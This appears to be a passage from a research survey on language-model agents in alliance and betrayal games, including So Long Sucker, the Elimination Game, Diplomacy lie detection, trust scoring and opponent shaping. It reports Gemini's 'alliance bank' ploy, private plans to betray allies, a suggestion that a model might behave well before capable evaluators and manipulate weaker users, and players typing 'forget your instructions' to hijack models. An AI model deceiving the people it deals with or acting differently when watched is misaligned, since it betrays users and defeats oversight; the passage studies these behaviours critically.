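Unlike Murphy's players, which begin with a command of language, the first learning agents for the chip game So Long Sucker had to start with the rules. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained them by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward from each possible action. They removed negotiation from the game, so a player with no chip to play was eliminated immediately and couldn't ask anyone for help.

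Three versions of the method each played 10,000 training games. Their rewards levelled off after about 2,000 games, at roughly half the maximum. The best version averaged 108 points a game, and random play averaged −9.

These points say little about strategy. An illegal move cost 5 points, and a legal move at step *t* earned

min(5, 83.3/*t*).

Sharan and Adak also describe a payoff for the winner, but this formula doesn't include one. The formula was meant to encourage short games, yet every legal move adds to the total. The best agent's games averaged 61 moves, and a game of that length with only legal moves would earn about 190 points. The agent's average of 108 points suggests that it was still making a fair number of illegal moves.

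Sharan and Adak didn't test the agents against people, and remark only that people usually grasp the rules within a few rounds. Their results show that the agents partly learned to follow the rules, but don't show whether they learned anything about alliances.

### Short games and long ones

Language models can be told the rules of a game, and they can negotiate. In January 2026, a developer who posts on the forum LessWrong as fernando yt had Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B play So Long Sucker. The four models played 146 games against each other, and Gemini played another 16 against copies of itself.

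In the best-known result, the model that won most often changed with the length of the game. In short games, with three chips per player and about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67% of the time and Gemini 9%. In long games, with seven chips per player and about 54 turns, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS 10%. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, the first full account of the study, attributes the change to manipulation that builds up over a longer game.

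The detailed results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* don't support that explanation. The headline takes its short games from the silent condition, in which the models couldn't send messages, and its long games from the talking one:

| Share of games won | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
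| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |

The reversal also appears when nobody can talk. Gemini won 9.3% of short silent games and 70% of long ones, so it must have been better at planning a long game, even if its messages also helped. *SLS-Bench v1*, a later ranking from the same project, lists 43 short games and 10 long ones, apparently for each condition. On those counts, Gemini won nine of ten long games with talking and seven without, a difference that could easily be luck. The difference was much clearer in short games, where it won 15 of 43 with talking and 4 without. If anything, talking helped Gemini more in short games, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its manipulation needed time to build up.

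### The alliance bank

Gemini's most striking tactic in So Long Sucker was to offer to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping. It called this arrangement an "alliance bank" and promised to return the chips once the board was clear, but later announced that the bank was closed and kept them. Accepting such an offer is dangerous because a player with no chips left depends on other players to give them some.

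According to the first account, Gemini never technically lied. But it broke its promise to return the chips, and it may never have meant to keep that promise.

The models had an optional tool for writing private thoughts, and some of these thoughts revealed planned lies. In one, Gemini planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue. It told Yellow that the two of them could win together. The study counts 107 contradictions between private thoughts and public messages. This count needs checking, because Apart Research attributes nine of the contradictions to GPT-OSS but reports that GPT-OSS never used the tool.

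The study classes GPT-OSS as a "bullshitter", a speaker who doesn't care what is true, because it wrote no private thoughts. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can plan before it answers without calling an optional tool.

Gemini behaved differently in the 16 games it played against copies of itself. The players never mentioned a bank, and they mentioned "rotation", a scheme for taking turns fairly, 377 times, compared with 12 in the games against other models. The first account concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players, and that a model might therefore behave well when capable evaluators test it and manipulate less capable users later.

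The change in the talk about rotation is too large to be chance, but it may have a simpler cause. When one copy proposes a rotation, the other three are likely to like the idea and repeat the word. The missing bank is weaker evidence. Gemini's bank came up only 23 times in all the games against other models, and if most of those mentions came from a few games, its absence from 16 games would not be surprising. The account also reports that the four copies each won about a quarter of the games, but identical players would do that on average however ruthlessly they played, unless the seats were unequal.

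### Against people

Between January 19 and February 19, 2026, the developer opened the game to the public. The follow-up, also called *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reports 605 completed games in which one person faced three models. People won 88.4% of them. Gemini 3 Flash, which had won 70% of the long silent games against other models, won 3.7%.

The follow-up concludes that Gemini's deception works on AI but not on people, but the results don't single out deception as the reason for Gemini's fall. People won 88.4% of the games, which left 11.6% for the three models, an average of 3.9% each. Gemini did about as well as that average, so its fall shows that people were far better at the game than any of the models.

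The models made the game easier for people by fighting each other, because a person could let them weaken one another and then deal with the survivors. When a model captured a pile and had to destroy a chip, it chose another model's chip 86% of the time and the person's 14%. Two of its three opponents were models, so picking an opponent at random would have meant choosing a model 67% of the time.

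People finished only about one in ten of the games they opened, so the winners may have been unusually keen players. The follow-up argues that people weren't quitting to avoid defeat, since the person had been eliminated in only 0.7% of the abandoned games. But 98% of those games ended before anyone had been eliminated, and a player can be losing badly before any eliminations happen.

Counts of suspicious phrases are also weak evidence of deceit. The follow-up found 1,245 "gaslighting" phrases in the games with people, but 1,000 of them were "as promised", which a player may also say when it has just kept a promise.

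In 12 games, people tried to take control of a model by typing commands such as "forget your instructions", but none of the models complied. The false commands that sometimes worked in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment were probably more convincing, because they imitated an administrator.

The study provides useful examples but is a poor basis for ranking models. One developer designed and ran it, and three of the four models were open ones that gave Gemini little competition in long games. *SLS-Bench v1* calls its rankings "not rigorous" because the models didn't all face the same opponents under the same conditions. Readers who tried the public version reported that it gave an error about a missing pile and that opponents repeated themselves. One reader's opponents kept claiming that players had been eliminated when everybody was still in. Some of the human players' wins may therefore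 be due more to confused opponents than to bargaining skill.

### The Elimination Game

In the game most similar to Agent Island, some models also lose track of the players. *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, describes this game as a contest among eight models that also ends with a jury. In each round, every player makes a public statement of up to 80 words and ranks the others as partners for private talks. Three private exchanges follow, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words, and then the players vote in secret. If a tie survives a second vote, the tied player with more votes over the whole game is eliminated.

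The jury matters more to a model's rating in Agent Island than in the Elimination Game. Agent Island's ratings count only the winner, whereas the Elimination Game rates models on their finishing places. The Elimination Game's published points come in sevenths, which fits a scale from 1 for first place to 0 for eighth. On that scale, a finalist that loses the jury's vote still gets 6/7, so a model can rank highly by surviving to the end even if the players it removed won't vote for it.

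The available ranking covers 24 models and dates from about spring 2025, so it doesn't show how current models perform. GPT-4.5 Preview was first with a rating of 6.68, and a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was second with 6.66, a negligible difference. The spread across the ranking was modest. If the scale is as described, GPT-4.5 finished between third and fourth on average, and the lowest-ranked model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, finished between fifth and sixth.

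The benchmark also charts how often each model betrayed somebody it had talked to in private. Readers noted that the Claude models did this most and GPT-4.5 nearly least. Models that betrayed often and models that betrayed rarely both reached the top, so frequent betrayal was evidently not necessary for success. The description of the measure mentions a private conversation but no agreement, so the measure may count votes against players the model had promised nothing.

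An ally can become a target late in a game because it would be hard to beat in the final. In one quotation from the games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to drop its closest ally for this reason. In another, Gemini 2.0 Flash offered its vote in return for a promise to tell the jury that it had masterminded an earlier elimination. Other models were still plotting against players who had already been eliminated. lechmazur chose these quotations for their entertainment value, so they don't show how common such behaviour was.

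### Behaviour as players drop out

The quotations suggest that the same model behaves differently when fewer players are left, but none of these projects has published a test of this. The So Long Sucker study, which looks most like such a test, varied the number of chips and started every game with four players. Gemini's rise in long games could therefore come from its play before anyone was eliminated.

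The Elimination Game separately records how often each model wins after reaching the final two. Readers of the chart of these win rates put o3-mini at 63% and o1 at little more than half. The rates compare models' success before a jury, but they don't show whether a model behaves differently in the final than in the first round. The betrayal rates don't show this either, because they combine all rounds.

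Imran ran 53 games of Coup, a card game in which six players bluff about their two hidden cards and are out when they lose both. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not challenge an attack that might have been a bluff, because the target was the biggest threat to its own chances. That reason no longer applies when only two players remain. In another game, GPT-5 used the discarded cards to calculate a 75% chance that its opponent's last card was a Duke, and did not challenge the claim. Both models adapted their reasoning to the situation, but Imran reports no figures by number of players left.

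Results from games without eliminations give some reason to expect differences between models in elimination games. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes experiments with repeated games. OpenAI's models became much less likely to defect as the end approached, and more likely to forgive, even though the threat of retaliation fades by then. In an elimination game with a jury, late betrayal is riskier because the victim can still retaliate with its vote.

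Researchers could use Murphy's public logs to answer the question for Agent Island. A full game has 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 25 elimination votes, so 999 games contain about 25,000 votes, along with the private talks that preceded them. Murphy plans to look for groups of cooperating models and distinct styles of play, but hasn't published an analysis by round.

Such an analysis would have to allow for two effects that could look like growing treachery. A player with *k* allies among *n* active players who voted at random would vote against an ally with probability

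*k*/(*n* − 1).

A player with one ally who votes at random has a 1/6 chance of voting against that ally at the start of Agent Island and a 1/2 chance when three players are left, although the player is no more disloyal than before. The players who reach the late rounds are also not a random sample. If ruthless models survive longer, the average rate of betrayal will rise even if no model changes its behaviour, so a comparison of early and late rounds has to follow the same model through both.

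## Adapting to other players' strategies

When players drop out of a game, the survivors may have to change how they deal with each other. A player that adapts well can infer how the others behave, respond to that behaviour, and influence what the others do or learn next. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at the others. Suppose France infers that England invades whenever the French coast is empty, and responds by keeping a fleet at home. If France also rewards England with support each time England holds back, England may learn to stop trying to invade.

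### Learning a strategy from observed play

Opponent modelling means estimating a player's strategy from its past moves. A common method starts with several candidate strategies and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of *s* ∝ old probability of *s* × probability of the observed play under *s*.

Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this in three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of four. Players may then bet, call or fold, adding at most one more chip each, and the highest card among those who haven't folded wins. Players show their cards only if at least two remain.

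Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program assigns equal probability to two strategies an opponent might be using. The first bets 10% of the time with the lowest card, and the second bets 40% of the time. The opponent bets, and the showdown reveals the lowest card. The probabilities of the two strategies change to 20% and 80%, which raises the program's estimate of how often the opponent bluffs with this card from 25% to 34%. The program should therefore call the opponent's bets more often. If the opponent's card stays hidden, the program has to average over the cards the opponent might have held.

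For each opponent in each seat, the program used ten candidate strategies scattered around an equilibrium strategy. It played an equilibrium strategy for the first 100 hands, then the best reply to its estimates of the opponents' strategies. The other entrants were ten programs that students had written for a class and three exact equilibrium strategies. Every group of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders.

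The modelling program won 48 thousandths of a chip per hand, while the equilibrium strategies won 37, 35 and 30. The standard errors were at most 0.6 thousandths, so luck doesn't explain the lead. Over 3,000 hands, the lead over the best equilibrium strategy amounts to about 33 chips.

The program's success depended on its initial assumptions. When Ganzfried and colleagues instead spread the candidates around random play, it lost 0.054 chips per hand and finished second to last. Playing a best reply to a bad model of the opponents can be much worse than ignoring them.

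The method would be harder to use in Diplomacy. With ten candidate strategies per opponent, the program has to weigh 100 combinations for two opponents, but a million for six. The method also estimates each opponent's strategy separately, which can hide an alliance. In the game of left and right, suppose two allies secretly toss a coin each round to choose a side for both of them. Each ally picks left half the time, so a program that models them separately predicts that they will differ in half the rounds and that it will win 1/3 on average. But the allies never differ, so it wins only 1/6 on average.

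### Detecting a deceptive offer

In full-press Diplomacy, a player can also learn from what others propose. The detector in *Should I Trust You?* uses Cicero's estimates of future reward to judge whether an offer is too good to be true. Suppose England proposes that France play *f*′ and promises to play *e*′ in return. Without the deal, they would play *f* and *e*. If *u*F and *u*E are the two players' expected rewards, the detector computes

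bait = *u*F(*f*′, *e*′) − *u*F(*f*, *e*′)

switch = *u*F(*f*′, *e*′) − *u*F(*f*′, *e*)

edge = *u*E(*f*′, *e*) − *u*E(*f*, *e*).

When England makes France an offer, the bait is what France gains by accepting if England keeps its word. The switch is what France loses if it accepts and England breaks its word, and the edge is what England gains by tricking France this way. In an invented example, France expects 0.24 if both carry out the plan, 0.18 if only England does, and 0.08 if only France does. The bait is then 0.06 and the switch 0.16, so the offer is tempting but dangerous. If the edge is also positive, France has good reason to be suspicious. A small neural network combines the three numbers with the wording of the message.

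The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games in which human players had marked their own lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that a method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector using bait, switch and edge | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
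| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the message with the orders Cicero predicts | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| An earlier neural network | 26.3% | 17.1% |

(One passage of the paper gives the earlier network's precision as 10.4%.)

Only 80 of the messages were lies, so flagging messages at random would give a precision of 8%. Llama did barely better when asked directly. The detector flagged about 20 messages and was wrong about one, in which Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. With so few flagged messages, the true precision could be as low as 75%. In a larger collection that included games between people and Cicero, human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the detector's warnings.

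The detector missed 61 lies, and 41 of them contained no specific proposal that it could evaluate. It can't calculate the bait in a false excuse or a vague assurance of friendship. It also needs a program that can value positions in the game, as Cicero can in Diplomacy. The tests measured how well it detects lies, but not whether its warnings help a player make better decisions.

### Knowing whom to trust

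Recognising an untrustworthy player may not help an agent that doesn't know how to respond. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed votes from four of the five agents. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. There was always a deal that all four honest agents could accept, but some of these agents held out for more.

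After each negotiation, the agents updated a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. Under two of the three methods tested, the rule was

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × score for the latest negotiation.

The third method counted favourable and unfavourable observations. By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals under any method. The agents reached more deals only when their instructions also explained how to use the scores in proposing and voting. The table shows results for Grok 4.1 Fast in groups with one hard bargainer.

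| What the agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Their own trust scores | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| Random scores, with advice on using them | 55.5% |
| Their own trust scores, with the same advice | 58.0% to 68.5% |

The largest gain was 23 percentage points. Sarker and colleagues conclude that the advice helps only if the scores are informative. That is probably right for the best methods, but random scores also produced a 10-point gain, only 2.5 points less than the weakest method. The gain with random scores could be chance, or the advice may have helped a little by itself.

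Sarker and colleagues gave the advice to agents that received trust scores formed without it, to test whether it improved their use of the scores and not just the scores themselves. The share of deals still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the agents had been failing to use information they already had. The effect varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur about 98% of the time when it chose its own criteria, but in groups with two hard bargainers its trust scores never significantly changed the number of deals.

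The voting rule helps explain why good detection wasn't enough. Since the saboteur can always vote no, an honest agent's proposal needs the votes of all three other honest agents. If each independently accepts with 60% probability, the proposal passes 22% of the time. At 70%, it passes 34% of the time. Some agents correctly predicted that the saboteur would reject a deal, concluded that the deal was lost, and rejected it too, although the four honest votes would have been enough.

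Language models also fail to use information that researchers can find inside them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, from the internal activity of three open models. The classifiers were usually more accurate than the models' stated estimates. Choosing the best action given the classifiers' estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. A classifier may extract information that the model can't easily use, but the result shows that a model's weak play doesn't prove that it has misread its opponent.

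Inferring an opponent's strategy more accurately doesn't necessarily make a player more cooperative either. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's reasoning in the fourteenth round of a game against an opponent who always cooperates. The model first judges that the opponent cooperates most of the time. After rereading the history, it concludes that the opponent always cooperates, and it soon decides to defect. This is a single example, but in general a player that is certain of an ally's loyalty may see a safe opportunity to betray it.

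Training can improve inference without producing more wins. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games with hidden teams, such as Avalon and Werewolf. The other players were language models that did not learn. When the trained models were rewarded only for winning, results were erratic. In Werewolf, where players are eliminated, the win rate peaked at about 88% but ended at 38%.

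Rewarding correct guesses about the hidden teams worked better. One model's accuracy in Avalon rose from 55% to 78%. Calling everybody good would score 60% in a standard five-player game, where three players are good, so the model started below that baseline. In Werewolf, the model improved most late in the game. Its F-score for identifying the wolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third, when there was more evidence from votes and eliminations. Zhang and colleagues report that training on both inference and influence, with all the players on one side learning together, also improved play in full games.

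### Training against a varied population

An agent can learn to respond to many kinds of player by practising with many kinds. In simple form, population training looks for the strategy θ that maximises

E over π from *P* of *V*(θ, π),

where *P* is a pool of other players' strategies and *V*(θ, π) is the agent's average reward when it plays with π. In self-play, the pool contains only copies of the agent. DORA, which learned Diplomacy this way and then did poorly among human-like players, shows the risk. As *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts it, "Training populations determine which opponents an agent learns to handle."

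Researchers have tried several ways to make the pool more varied. *PopGen* (2026) compares its method with four others. One, Fictitious Co-Play, adds partly trained versions of the agents so the learner meets partners of different skill. Another, maximum-entropy training, rewards the population for behaving in different ways. PopGen uses a language model to generate partners with recognisably different habits, then tests the learner with partners it did not meet in training.

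In these tests, the whole team shares a reward, so no partner has a reason to betray the learner. An average score over the pool can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that scores 10 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth still averages 9, but in a game of alliances the tenth might eliminate it. *PopGen* therefore also reports the agent's worst result with any of the unfamiliar partners.

Language models can prepare for varied opponents without any training. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, have a model write a strategy for every player and then revise each one repeatedly:

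next strategy for *i* = best reply to the average of each other player's past strategies.

In tests on 13 negotiations and competitive games, this method beat other ways of prompting the model, including against opponents who adapted to exploit it. The model settles on a strategy before play begins, so the method improves preparation rather than adaptation during a game.

An agent that revises its strategy between games can overreact to the most recent game. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, reduce this risk by testing each revision against saved copies of past opponents. Their agent adopts a revision only if it does better than the current strategy by a set margin. The agent ended closer to equilibrium than one without this test, and changed its strategy far fewer times.

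### Shaping what others learn

An ordinary learner treats the other players as a fixed part of the world. Opponent shaping takes into account that they are learning too, and that the agent's behaviour affects what they learn. The original method, LOLA, comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' strategies and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected rewards, an ordinary learner tries to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to increase

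*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the change that player 2 is about to make if it is an ordinary learner, ∇₂ is the slope with respect to player 2's strategy, and η is the size of its learning step. Player 1 therefore changes its own strategy in proportion to

∇₁*V*₁ + η (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

The first term is ordinary learning. The second measures how player 1 would benefit by changing the direction in which player 2 learns.

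An invented example with favours shows the difference. Player 2 does player 1 a favour with probability *y*, and player 1 returns it with probability *x*. A favour costs 1 and is worth 3 to whoever receives it, so

*V*₁ = 3*y* − *xy* and *V*₂ = 3*xy* − *y*.

Returning a favour lowers player 1's immediate payoff. The slope of *V*₁ with respect to *x* is −*y*, so an ordinary learner returns fewer and fewer favours. Once *x* falls below 1/3, player 2 also learns to stop doing favours. For a LOLA learner, the second term adds η × (3 − *x*) × 3 to this slope. If *x* and *y* are both 1/2 and η is 0.1, the total is −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, so player 1 learns to return more favours because this teaches player 2 to do more favours.

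In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, while ordinary learners ended up defecting. But LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is inconsistent when both players use LOLA, since each tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other doing the same. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead.

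*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) avoids these assumptions. Its shaper plays five consecutive 20-round games against a learner that updates its strategy after each game. The shaper updates only after all five, to maximise its total reward over the 100 rounds, so it can learn how its behaviour in early games affects the learner in later ones. Both players are copies of a small language model with 2 billion parameters.

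| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken (each player wants the other to give way) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt (cooperation pays best, but only if both cooperate) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The same method can therefore exploit a partner or lead both players to a better result, depending on the game. The opponent in the prisoner's dilemma was a poor learner, since it kept cooperating for almost nothing when it could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. A stronger learner might avoid being exploited. The players also could not talk to each other.

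Shaping can also produce an agent that is hard to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with another shaping method. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated with copies of itself and with a player that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. In a game where players exchange messages and then divide goods, it cooperated with agents that had learned to maximise the group's total reward and avoided being exploited by agents that had learned to maximise their own.

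In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that a varied population can lead to shaping without a special learning rule. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents weren't told whom they were facing.

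These agents learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, or told the agents who their opponent was, they ended up defecting. The explanation has three steps:

1. An agent that meets many unknown opponents learns to identify each one during the game and to adopt the best reply.
2. This makes it possible to exploit the agent. A partner can behave so that the agent's best reply is to cooperate, while the partner takes the larger share.
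3. When two learners both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both learn to cooperate.

Weis and colleagues confirmed each step in a separate experiment. All the experiments had only two players, though, and an agent under this kind of pressure in Diplomacy could look for another ally instead of giving in. Shaping also takes time to work, so a player has little reason to teach a rival good habits if it can eliminate the rival next turn.

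### New partners, new games and sudden changes

The Concordia contest tested whether language-model agents could cooperate with strangers in unfamiliar situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The players' interests partly overlapped in all five types of scene: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, forming an alliance between villages, and playing social dilemmas on a reality show.

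The contest put each agent in two kinds of group. As a "resident", copies of the agent formed the majority, which tested whether they would still cooperate with a few outsiders present. As a "visitor", the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. An agent that does well only among its own copies would fail as a visitor. Testing both roles matters because models can behave differently with copies of themselves, as Gemini did in So Long Sucker.

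The teams developed their agents on public scenes, and the organisers then tested them on 14 new scenes in which some of their partners were unfamiliar. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenes that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

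Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenes, so they may have fitted their code too closely to those scenes. The new scenes varied the time, place and number of players within the same five types, so the contest didn't test transfer to an entirely different game. The contest used a small model in 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

A more recent result is more encouraging about adapting to new partners. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to bargain. The model earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and also did well against stronger opponents it hadn't met in training and against hostile ones. But the bargaining involved only two parties, so the model never had to choose an ally.

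None of these experiments with rivals replaced a player mid-game. Research on open ad hoc teamwork does change the players an agent works with during play, but they are teammates. The closest test with opponents is in *SAGE* (2026), where opponents changed their playing style at round 20 of a 40-round game. A version of the agent that used Bayesian estimates did worse than the standard version because it adapted more slowly.

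A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a program considers two possible styles, and each round's evidence favours the true one by four to one. After 20 rounds, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of the true style. If the opponent then switches styles, it takes another 20 rounds to bring the odds back to even, and by then the game is over. A program that gives less weight to old evidence would detect the switch sooner but be less certain about the style of an opponent that never changed.

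The trust scores in Sarker and colleagues' study have a milder form of the same problem. The same agent was the saboteur in all 20 negotiations. If an ally with a trust score of 0.9 became a saboteur and earned 0.1 for each later negotiation, its score would fall to 0.66 after the first betrayal and 0.49 after the second, just below the neutral starting value of 0.5. In a game with eliminations, the first betrayal might be enough to put the victim out.
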